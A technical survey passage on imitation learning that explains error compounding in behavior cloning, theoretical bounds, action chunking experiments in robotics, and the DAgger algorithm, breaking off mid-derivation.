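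Demonstrations alone can be enough if the expert visits a wide range of states. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) assume that the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. The learner's error in the states it visits is then at most $C\varepsilon$, and the execution error is at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. For the 600-step drive with an on-expert error of 1 in 6,000, if $C = 5$ and $u = 30$, the limit is 15 bad steps instead of 60. In the junction example $C$ is infinite, because the expert never visits the wrong road. Spencer and colleagues speculate that a finite $C$ is fairly common in real applications, but this is hard to check for a car whose camera almost never records the same image twice.

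### What a given number of demonstrations can achieve

These bounds all take the error rate as given, but it depends on the amount of data. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behavior cloning makes no mistakes on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The demonstration shows the right action at the junction and on the right road, and a learner that copies both never reaches the wrong road. The example therefore proves that a policy with error $\varepsilon$ can do very badly, but not that training would produce one.

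Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any algorithm can do with $n$ demonstrations in a world with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, where the expert's rule can change from one step to the next. At each step, the chance of being in a state that the demonstrations never showed at that step is at most about $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. Using this as the error rate in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives behavior cloning an execution error of at most about

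$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{n}.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that acts for $n$ runs and asks the expert about the states it reaches. They built problems in which a wrong guess in an unfamiliar state ruins the rest of the run. The learner has to guess there because it doesn't know which action the expert would take or where its own actions would lead.

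A learner that knows the dynamics can do better because it can plan a way back to familiar states. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the best possible dependence on the horizon is then $T^{3/2}$ and that an efficient algorithm achieves it. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants, reducing the execution error to 1 takes about 10 million demonstrations if the learner doesn't know the dynamics and about 1 million if it does.

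The result about asking the expert comes from problems in which mistakes do great harm, so it is also less discouraging for problems in which they don't. If the expert can always recover with little loss, corrections can reduce error growth to linear in this setting, while a learner with only recordings may still face quadratic growth.

### Why the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth

If a task has 1,000 states and a different rule at each of 100 steps, the learner must learn the expert's action in 100,000 separate cases. A neural network usually applies the same parameters at every step, so what it learns about one step also helps with the others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behavior cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound when parameters are shared in this way.

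Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, the set of policies the learner can choose from, and let $B = \log|\Pi|$ measure its size. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can earn. For example, $R = 1$ if a robot gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $R = T$ if it can earn up to 1 at each of the $T$ steps.

The older argument starts from supervised learning theory, which gives a per-step error of about $B/n$ after $n$ demonstrations. The error depends on the number of demonstrations rather than the number of steps because steps in the same run aren't independent. Following Ross and Bagnell, the argument then multiplies this error by $RT$, because the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake and each mistake can lose the whole reward. The result is $RTB/n$, which is quadratic in $T$ if $R = T$.

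Each estimate is accurate for some problems, but they describe opposite patterns of error. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at 1% of steps, in runs of 100 steps. If the mistakes all come in the 1% of runs that take place in fog, the other 99% of runs are perfect, but the error is hard to remove because 200 demonstrations contain only about two foggy runs. If each step instead has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, 63% of runs contain at least one and might be ruined. But the same 200 demonstrations now contain 20,000 steps that could reveal the flaw, so training should push the error far below 1%. The older argument combines the slow learning of the first case with the widespread damage of the second.

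Treating each trajectory as a single example avoids this. For a deterministic expert, let $q$ be the probability that the learner would repeat every action in a demonstration:

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad -\log q = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum on the right is the ordinary logarithmic loss, added up over the trajectory. A learner that repeats all the expert's actions loses nothing, and one that departs from them loses at most $R$, so

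$$\text{execution error} \;\le\; R\,\mathbb{E}[1-q] \;\le\; R\,\mathbb{E}[-\log q].$$

The last step uses $1 - q \le -\log q$. No extra factor of $T$ appears because the loss already covers the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run.

It remains to show that training makes $\mathbb{E}[1-q]$ small. Foster and colleagues used the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories. This is the sum of $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q})^2$ over all trajectories, where $P$ and $Q$ are the two probabilities of each. For a deterministic expert it equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[1-\sqrt q]$, which is at least $\mathbb{E}[1-q]$. If the expert's policy is in $\Pi$, the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss has a squared distance of at most

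$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a class of a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.034. The learner would therefore depart from the expert in at most 3.4% of runs, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

Up to constants, the execution error is then $RB/n$. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, each with its own parameters, $B$ is $T$ times the size $B_1$ of the class for one step, and the older rate returns:

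| Reward | Same parameters at every step, older argument | Same parameters at every step, logarithmic loss | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per run | $TB/n$ | $B/n$ | $TB_1/n$ |
| Up to 1 per step | $T^2B/n$ | $TB/n$ | $T^2B_1/n$ |

The last column agrees with the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues found in 2020, because their expert could follow a different rule at every step. With shared parameters, growth is at most linear, and it disappears for tasks scored only on success or failure. $B$ can still grow if longer tasks need a more complicated policy.

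Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert for corrections can't improve on these rates without further assumptions about the policy class, even in otherwise benign problems. Some loss is unavoidable because training can miss a rare situation. Suppose one run in $n$ happens in weather that calls for different driving. There is about a 37% chance that $n$ demonstrations include no such run, and a learner that practices for $n$ runs under supervision has the same chance of missing it. Either learner might then drive wrongly for an entire run, which gives an expected loss on the order of $R/n$.

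### Experts who vary their actions

Learning is slower if the expert acts at random. One demonstration is enough to show what a consistent driver does at a fork, but if the driver goes left 70% of the time, an estimate from 100 drives typically misses the true frequency by 4 or 5 percentage points. Reducing this error to half a point takes 10,000 drives. With $n$ demonstrations, this kind of error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

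The main term in Foster and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 B/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change the total reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than $R^2$. A driver who picks randomly between two equally good roads also has $\sigma^2 = 0$, so the learner doesn't need to match how often the driver takes each road. For tasks with a single success or failure, the bound still doesn't depend directly on the horizon.

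Rajaraman and colleagues proved a faster rate in 2020 for a finite set of states. Their learner's error shrinks as $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the expert is stochastic. The learner copies the action frequencies it saw in each state. Those frequencies are too high in some datasets and too low in others, but they are correct on average, so the expected loss comes only from states missing from the data. This result holds on average over possible datasets, and a particular dataset can still be misleading.

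### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by varying the number and length of the demonstrations they trained learners on. Their tasks included Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't get a larger total just from having more steps. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the horizon on either task. They also trained a language model to complete sequences of brackets so that every opening bracket had a matching closing one, and the results broadly supported the theory.

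The experts in these experiments were trained neural networks, which another network can imitate much more closely than it can a person. Spencer and colleagues had already found that plain behavior cloning did very well on common simulated benchmarks once the policy class was flexible enough, so they argued that such benchmarks can't reproduce the compounding errors of real robots. The experiments by Foster and colleagues therefore show that long tasks aren't necessarily a problem when the researchers' assumptions roughly hold, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice.

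### When no available policy matches the expert

The most important assumption is realizability, meaning the policy class contains the expert's policy. *An Invitation to Imitation* considers this far too strict in general, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adds that the class must also be small for the guarantee to be useful. For a model that learns from students' written answers, meeting both conditions would require a compact description of how those particular students write their answers.

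A policy class is misspecified if it doesn't contain the expert. This happens when the expert remembers something the learner can't see, or when a small model imitates a much larger one. Misspecification may also explain what happened in the racing game. The same kind of simple linear policy drove almost without failures after training with corrections from the teacher, so the class contained a good driver, though probably not one that matched the human's steering in every image. If so, more ordinary demonstrations would bring the learner closer to its best fit in the states the human visited, without making it reliable in other states.

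Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how misspecification affects Foster and colleagues' guarantee. They treated text generation as imitation, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of one. They constructed problems in which the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of $\eta$ from the expert over whole trajectories, but the logarithmic loss selects a policy with a distance of about $\eta T$, up to a constant limit, even with unlimited data. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that distance would be about 0.1, a thousand times that of the best policy.

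In those problems, all the policies give reasonable probabilities to the expert's actions. The result can be worse if some policies give zero probability to an action the expert takes. The logarithmic loss is then infinite, so a single rare action can rule out an otherwise excellent policy. Rohatgi and colleagues reduced this problem by smoothing the loss, which requires access to the expert's probabilities, and by adding a form of cross-validation. The distance then grows by a factor of at most about $T$.

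They also proved that, in general, no method that sums a separate loss for each step, including the losses used in interactive methods, can avoid a factor of this order. This is consistent with the linear bound for learners that are accurate in their own states, which also grows with $T$. An estimator that compares pairs of policies on whole trajectories keeps the factor constant, so the data contain enough information to avoid the growth. However, this estimator is impractical to compute.

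Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simple class of text models. With only two possible tokens, an algorithm can reduce the factor from $T$ to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$, but the computation grows quickly with $K$. This is a worst-case result, and errors don't have to grow this way in every misspecified problem. If the class contains a policy close to the expert under a stricter measure of distance, the ordinary logarithmic loss still works well.

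The size of the mismatch between a real robot's policy class and a human expert is usually unknown, so these results can't predict how often a particular robot will fail, but they do help diagnose failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, recommends tracing failures to the history the policy sees, training choices, changes at deployment or gaps in the data, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. For example, a policy that fails in weather missing from its data needs more varied demonstrations, while one that can't represent what the expert did may need a larger network or a longer memory.

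The argument for deterministic experts relies on the learner repeating each action exactly, which is harder when actions are continuous. A policy can match a discrete choice such as "left" exactly, but its steering angle will almost always differ slightly from the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system.

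## Why are continuous actions harder to imitate, and why does predicting several at once help?

With continuous actions, a learner may never match the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give an example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, where the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the expert's action changes no faster than the state. With $n$ noise-free examples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$. After 1,000 examples, its actions are off by only about 0.001, but in the worst case none of them match the expert's exactly, so the 0-1 loss counts them all as mistakes.

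Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values makes exact copying possible again, but it adds its own small errors. With or without rounding, the result depends on how small errors affect later states.

### Stable systems and unstable learners

Control theorists write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, and call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this, in which the effects fade exponentially. Take two runs of the same system, one with states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$, the other with states $\tilde x_t$ and actions $\tilde u_t$. There must be constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that, for any two runs,

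$$\|x_{t+1} - \tilde x_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - \tilde x_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - \tilde u_k\|.$$

The first term accounts for any difference in where the runs started, and the sum for differences in their actions, with older action differences counting for less. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the effect of a disturbance falls to about a third of its original size in ten steps.

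A system is open-loop stable if this holds when its actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable with a particular policy if this holds when that policy chooses each action based on the current state.

Consider a system with a single number as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t.$$

The system $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ is stable in open loop, since the state shrinks by 10% per step without any action. It is also stable in closed loop with the expert, whose action $u = -0.4x$ halves the state at every step. Suppose a learner wrongly uses $u = 0.2x$. If the demonstrations all start within 0.001 of zero, the learner's predictions on them are never off by more than 0.0006. But when the learner acts on its own, it multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step, so a state of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps. With no action, it would have shrunk almost to zero.

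The squared error from this mistake is at most 0.00000036, which gives training little signal to correct it. Yet a learner that considers only straight-line policies could recover the expert's factor of $-0.4$ from a single noise-free example with a nonzero state. To show that no learning method can avoid the problem, Simchowitz and colleagues needed a case in which the recordings don't contain the answer.

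### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. The state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and there is a separate action for each. With one choice of the constants, the systems are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $p$ | $1.2p + 0.3q + u_p$ | $-0.95p + 0.3q + u_p$ |
| Next $q$ | $-0.3p + 0.6q + u_q$ | $0.6q + u_q$ |
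| Expert's $u_p$ | $-1.2p - 0.3q$ | $0.95p - 0.3q$ |
| Expert's $u_q$ | $0.3p$ | $0$ |

Both systems are stable in open loop. In system A, $p$ would grow by 20% per step on its own, but a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and $q$ then pulls $p$ back. Each system is also stable under its own expert, which brings $p$ to zero in one step and lets $q$ shrink by 40% per step.

If the demonstrations start with $p = 0$, then $p$ stays at zero and both experts use $u_p = -0.3q$ and $u_q = 0$, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two systems. Copying $u_p = -0.3q$ cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$, which kept system A under control. The learner must then choose its own response to $p$, say $ap$, which multiplies $p$ by $1.2 + a$ in system A and by $-0.95 + a$ in system B. These two numbers are 2.15 apart whatever $a$ is, so at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.075 or more. In that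 system, an error in $p$ grows nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert's response to $q$.

The proof also needs a source for the first small error in $p$. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated function of the state. The expert applies this function perfectly and lands exactly on zero. The learner has only $n$ examples of the function, so it misses zero by about $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as a power of $n$.

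In the full theorem, some learner can bring its on-expert error down to about $\varepsilon_n$, but every learner restricted to simple policies has an execution error of at least about

$$\min\big\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\big\}$$

in at least one of the possible systems. Here $L$ limits how fast the learner's action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that rate itself changes. Until it reaches the ceiling, the error doubles about every 14 steps. If $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting 100 extra steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

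This holds however the learner uses the recordings, including behavior cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further trials, and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings that include rewards. But it depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, because a learner that knew it was in system A could consider only policies that keep system A stable.

### What the learner would need to escape

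A policy is simple here if it is smooth, looks only at the current state, and has the same amount of randomness in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of these conditions can defeat their construction. They illustrate this with a smaller problem, in which the next state is either $\rho x + u$ or $-\rho x + u$ and the learner doesn't know the sign. With $\rho = 1.1$, a learner can alternate between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$. One of these actions sets the state to zero, at worst after one step in which the state grew by a factor of 2.2. A learner with memory can infer the sign from how the state responded to its last action.

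A learner can also pick between the two actions at random. It then has a 50% chance of cancelling the state at each step, but every wrong guess more than doubles the error. In about one run in 1,000, the learner guesses wrong ten times in a row, and the error grows to more than 2,600 times its original size. Random choice also limits the damage to rare runs in the two-coordinate construction, but doesn't eliminate it. For a broad class of such policies, the execution error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra data than the on-expert error does.

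None of this helps if the system can be unstable in open loop. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the execution error can then grow as $2^T$ for any algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert, even if its policy uses memory and randomness. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 43 for a horizon of 100, because in low dimensions a learner can still avoid this growth with tricks like the ones above.

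More varied demonstrations help. If the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough at every step after the first, the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning grows at most linearly with the horizon, apart from a small term for states near the edge of the data. This holds even if the system is unstable in open loop, as long as the expert stabilizes it. In the one-number example, demonstrations that started anywhere between $-1$ and 1 would expose errors of up to 0.6 instead of 0.0006. But a good expert reduces this variety as it acts. In that example, an expert starting at 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Disturbing the expert during recording can restore some of the spread.

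Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the system from their proof. With ordinary regression, the error on held-out expert data kept falling during training while the policy's own runs got worse. Random actions did better than any trained policy on long runs, because the system damped each random push. Diffusion policies did better than regression, and improved further when they carried out four or eight actions at a time.

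Diffusion's advantage is surprising, since this expert has only one strategy. One possible reason is that a diffusion policy's randomness can vary with the state. However, Pan and colleagues roughly matched flow policies on robotics benchmarks with a policy that has no randomness, so this can't be the whole explanation on those benchmarks.

### Action chunks

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts from one observation. The policy carries out all or part of the chunk before using a new observation. Chunks became popular in robotics in 2023 through Diffusion Policy and ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues developed for low-cost two-armed robots. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since ACT has used action chunks.

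Carrying out several actions before observing again makes the robot slower to react. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that some policies act for half a second to a full second between observations. Success still tends to rise at first as the robot carries out more actions per observation, then fall once the chunks are too long. This is odd, because planning methods and reinforcement learning usually work best when they replan as often as possible.

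Zhao and colleagues argued that chunks help with pauses in the demonstrations and reduce the number of decisions in a task, which leaves fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Chunks also give a slow network time to compute its next prediction, but this can't be the only reason they work, because they also help in simulators that wait for the policy.

The one-number system shows how a chunk can rescue a bad policy. The learner still wrongly wants $u = 0.2x$, but it has picked up from the demonstrations that the state halves at every step. It looks once and commits to ten actions, $0.2x(0.5)^i$ for $i = 0, \dots, 9$. After these ten steps, the state is

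$$0.9^{10}x + \sum_{i=0}^{9} 0.9^{\,9-i}\cdot 0.2\,(0.5)^i\,x \;\approx\; 0.349x + 0.174x \;\approx\; 0.52x.$$

The state shrinks to about half its size with every chunk. After 100 steps, it has fallen from 0.001 to about 0.0000015 instead of growing to 14. The actions still push in the wrong direction, but they fade as planned while the system's own damping continues to shrink the state.

This works only if the learner carries out enough of the chunk. If it predicts ten actions but carries out only the first before looking again, it multiplies the state by 1.1 each time, as before. With three actions per look the factor is 1.03, and with four it falls to 0.95.

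### Stability as the explanation

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They treat a chunk as the list of actions a policy would take inside some model of the system. In the example, the learner's plan fits a model in which the next state is $0.3x + u$, where the policy $u = 0.2x$ does halve the state. Both the model and the policy are wrong, but running the chunks is still stable if the real system is stable in open loop, the policy is stable inside its own model, and the chunks are long enough. The error over a run is then at most a constant times the on-expert error, however long the run. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy.

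Many robot arms meet the stability condition if the policy's actions are target positions for the hand. A fast low-level controller moves the hand to each target and holds it there, so a slightly wrong target causes only a slightly wrong position. Without such a controller, chunks can be harmful. If the state in the one-number system grew by 20% per step instead of shrinking by 10%, an error in the first action of a ten-step chunk would be about five times as large by the time the learner next observed the state.

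Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang, the simulated assembly task. To rule out hidden information and human inconsistency, they trained a deterministic policy that saw the full state and used it as the expert. From 100 of its runs, they trained learners to predict chunks of different lengths, and varied how many of the predicted actions each learner carried out. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while prediction length mattered much less. Chunks also helped with 50 demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without a stabilizing low-level controller, chunks made performance much worse, as the theory predicts.

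The experiment shows that chunks can help even when the expert is perfectly consistent and the learner sees everything. But most demonstrations come from people, who introduce a further problem.

### Experts with memory

An expert is Markovian if its action depends only on what the learner can currently observe. People are not Markovian, because they remember what they just tried and may have a plan the camera can't record. But most robot policies take only the last one or two images as input.

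Suppose an expert always pauses for ten steps before grasping an object. The images recorded during the pause look alike, and the expert keeps waiting after about nine out of ten of them. A policy that imitates these frequencies has a 10% chance of moving at each step, so in about 12% of cases it waits for more than 20 steps. A policy that always takes the most common action never moves. Two possible fixes are to predict a chunk of actions that starts before the pause and covers all of it, or to give the policy a memory long enough to show how long the robot has already waited.

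Zeng and colleagues tested whether this explains the benefit of chunks by changing the expert. One task was to pick up a table leg and screw it into a simulated tabletop. They first wrote a scripted expert that used only the current and previous states, which made it Markovian for a learner that saw two images. For a second set of demonstrations, they added human-like habits to the script: hidden offsets chosen at the start of a run, delays of up to 16 steps before moving on, and repeated attempts to line up the leg. A person controlling the robot provided a third set, and each set contained 200 runs. All the learners were diffusion policies that saw two images and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions the robot carried out.

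With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot took an intermediate number of actions per look. With the Markovian script, it was highest when the robot looked again after every action. Adding the human-like habits to the script made taking several actions per look work better again. Zeng and colleagues found the same difference between human and Markovian experts in Push-T, gear insertion and a simulated kitchen. The failures also fit their explanation, since policies that looked again after each action often hovered over the table leg and lined up repeatedly without grasping it.

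Zeng and colleagues then tested how much compounding errors contributed by training on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations from the two scripts. With 100 demonstrations, even a learner trained on the Markovian script did best with chunks of four actions. From 200 upward, more data only slightly favored shorter chunks. Three rounds of expert corrections in situations where the learner had failed didn't noticeably change the best chunk length for the script with human-like habits, and shortened it only slightly for the Markovian one. They conclude that compounding errors matter, but less than the expert's memory once there is a moderate amount of data.

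If short memory is the problem, a longer memory should make chunks unnecessary. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions per look fell from six when the policy saw two images to one or two when it saw 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human-like habits, the best policies saw 12 to 20 images, carried out fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two images, which carried out six actions at a time. Each figure comes from 500 test runs, so the 2.6-point gap could be partly due to chance. The shift toward shorter chunks is better evidence because it appeared in all four simulated tasks.

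It also appeared on physical robots in two delicate tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag:

| Images the policy sees | Actions per look | Success, single pill | Success, paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so 90% and 75% are not clearly different. But in both tasks the policy with a short memory did best with long chunks, and the policy that saw eight images did best with short ones. Performance fell again with 12 images. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the extra data that a longer history requires. A longer history can also lead the learner to rely on misleading shortcuts.

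### Old observations and random delays

A robot carrying out a chunk of actions makes fewer decisions and also bases most of its actions on an old observation. Lazzati and colleagues separated these two effects using a delayed policy, which makes a new prediction at every step but uses the image from several steps ago.

They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and then ran them in several ways. The single-step version looks at the newest image and carries out one action. The fixed-delay version always uses an image of the same age. The random-delay version picks the age afresh at every step, and the averaging version takes the mean of the actions predicted from images of different ages. Success rates on some of the simulated benchmarks were:

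| How the policy runs | LIBERO-90 | LIBERO-10 | Tool-Hang | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 68.9% | 19.8% | 28.0% | 3.3% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 88.7% | 75.2% | 12.6% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 86.8% | 51.6% | 7.9% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 12.1% |
| Average over delays | 92.7% | 86.0% | 42.2% | 12.2% |

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, the fixed delay did better than chunks even though the policy made a new decision at every step, so making fewer decisions can't be essential there. Lazzati and colleagues also found that an image from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the person's action better than the current image. This suggests that the demonstrators weren't Markovian. In one task they paused at a drawer handle before pulling, and the single-step policy's predictions were much worse at that point.

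But these habits didn't explain most of the differences between tasks. For each of the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much better an old image predicted the person's actions than the current one did. This measure had little correlation with how much chunks improved success. In several tasks, the single-step policy predicted the expert's actions about as well as the other policies did but still failed much more often.

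They attribute part of the remaining benefit to slower error growth. An older state has had less time to drift away from the demonstrations, so it is more familiar to the learner. The one-number system behaves this way too. If the learner plans from the state five steps ago, its action is $0.2(0.5)^5 x_{t-5}$, or $0.00625\,x_{t-5}$, and in the long run the state shrinks by about 9% per step. The action is so small that the shrinking comes mainly from the system's own damping.

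Lazzati and colleagues proved a related result for smooth systems in which disturbances don't grow on their own but needn't fade either. The execution error of a single-step policy can grow as $2^T$. With a chunk or a delay of $k$ steps, it grows at most as $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the policy predicts the expert well that far ahead. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, this reduces the factor from about $10^{30}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that disturbances fade.

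A fixed delay succeeded only 51.6% of the time on Tool-Hang. Lazzati and colleagues explain the difference through ensembles, which combine several predictors so that their individual errors matter less. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from images taken at many different times before it, and carrying out a chunk uses all of these predictions in turn. The random-delay version uses them too and recovered most of the lost success. It also matched or exceeded chunks in three tasks on a physical robot arm, including taking bread out of a toaster, with 50 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task.

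The ensemble explanation is incomplete, although the results for random delays seem to support it. Averaging predictions, as ordinary ensembles often do, reduced the prediction error but succeeded only 42.2% of the time on Tool-Hang, so something about switching between predictions must also matter. Combining separately trained networks worked better, raising the best result from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool-Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport, a task for two robot arms.

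### Where the explanations agree and conflict

| Study | Experts | Demonstrations per task | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A deterministic policy | 50 or 100 on Tool-Hang | Predicting longer chunks and carrying out longer chunks |
| Zeng and colleagues | People, scripts and a trained policy | 100 to 1,000 | Markovian and non-Markovian experts, short and long memory |
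| Lazzati and colleagues | People | 50 or 200 | Chunks, fixed delays and random delays |

Predicting several actions at once can help a network learn useful features, but in all three studies the largest gains came from how the robot used the predictions. The studies agree that errors can compound and that people who rely on memory can be hard for a policy without memory to imitate, but they disagree about which problem matters more.

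The amount of data probably explains much of the conflict between Zhang's and Zeng's results. Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped with a Markovian expert and at most 100 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped with 100 demonstrations, but not with 200 or more. They suggest another explanation too: the expert in the Tool-Hang experiment succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs might have made the data non-Markovian. This seems less likely, because discarding runs can't change which action a deterministic expert takes in a given state.

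The disagreement between Zeng and Lazzati is harder to resolve. Zeng and colleagues changed the expert's habits directly and kept the rest of the setup the same, which gives stronger causal evidence than a correlation across tasks. Their result shows that an expert's memory can create the need for chunks, but not that memory is the main reason in every dataset. Compounding errors may matter more in LIBERO-90, which has only 50 demonstrations per task, although one network learns from all 90 tasks.

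They also disagree about the remedy. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a long history usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data needed to learn from so many possible histories. Zeng and colleagues got good results from long histories, but they used at least 160 demonstrations and, in most tasks, a network designed for long histories. Chunks or random delays are therefore safer for a robot with a few dozen demonstrations, while a longer history becomes more attractive as the dataset grows.

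How often the robot acts also matters. Lazzati and colleagues ran most of their experiments at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunks, but they improved considerably when each prediction covered five actions instead of one. A person guiding a robot by eye probably adjusts the movement only 2 to 10 times per second. At these higher rates, many consecutive actions therefore belong to one human decision, and a policy that predicts them separately can break it up.

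## Can corrections and disturbed demonstrations teach recovery?

Action chunks can slow the growth of errors, but they don't teach the learner how to return once it has left the expert's usual path. Competent experts rarely leave that path, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. An expert can provide these examples by labeling states that the learner has reached, or by recovering from deliberate disturbances while recording. Other methods aim to make better use of existing recordings.

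### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$.
2. In round $i$, run a policy that takes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ at each step and the learner's action otherwise. In the first round $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert does the whole task.
3. Have the expert label every state in these runs with the action they would take there, even if the learner's action was the one carried out.
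4. Add the labeled states to $D$.
5. Train the next learner on all of $D$, and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is zero after the first round, so the learner controls every later run. Suppose the lane-keeping car drifts half a meter toward the shoulder. The driver steers as if to bring the car back, but the steering wheel doesn't move the tires, so the car continues to follow the network. The camera image and the driver's steering angle go into $D$, so the next network trains on examples from that part of the lane. It will make other mistakes, and the driver labels the resulting images in the next round.

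Ross and Bagnell had proposed two related methods in 2010. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier steps' policies reach. One minute of driving at ten steps per second requires training 600 policies in sequence, and nothing is usable until the last one is finished. SMILe adds a new policy to a random mixture in every round while reducing the expert's share. Training can stop at any round, but the mixture keeps its early, worse policies and may pick one of them at any step.

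### Why training on all the data works

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, in which an algorithm must choose a policy in each round before it sees that round's loss function $\ell_i$. Its average regret is how much worse it does than the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

A no-regret algorithm brings the average regret to zero as $N$ grows, however the loss functions change between rounds. One such algorithm always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far, which is what training on all of $D$ does. For example, if the policy is a single number and the loss is squared error, the best number so far is the average of all the labels, and the $n$th label can move that average by at most $1/n$ of the labels' range. The choice soon settles, so the average regret shrinks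 roughly as $(\log N)/N$. A learner trained only on the newest labels could keep switching back and forth between policies.

Ross and colleagues let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ in the states reached in round $i$. If the learner controlled that round, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its error in its own states, which is the error that plain cloning leaves unchecked. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy over the states from all rounds. The best learner can't be worse than the average one, so

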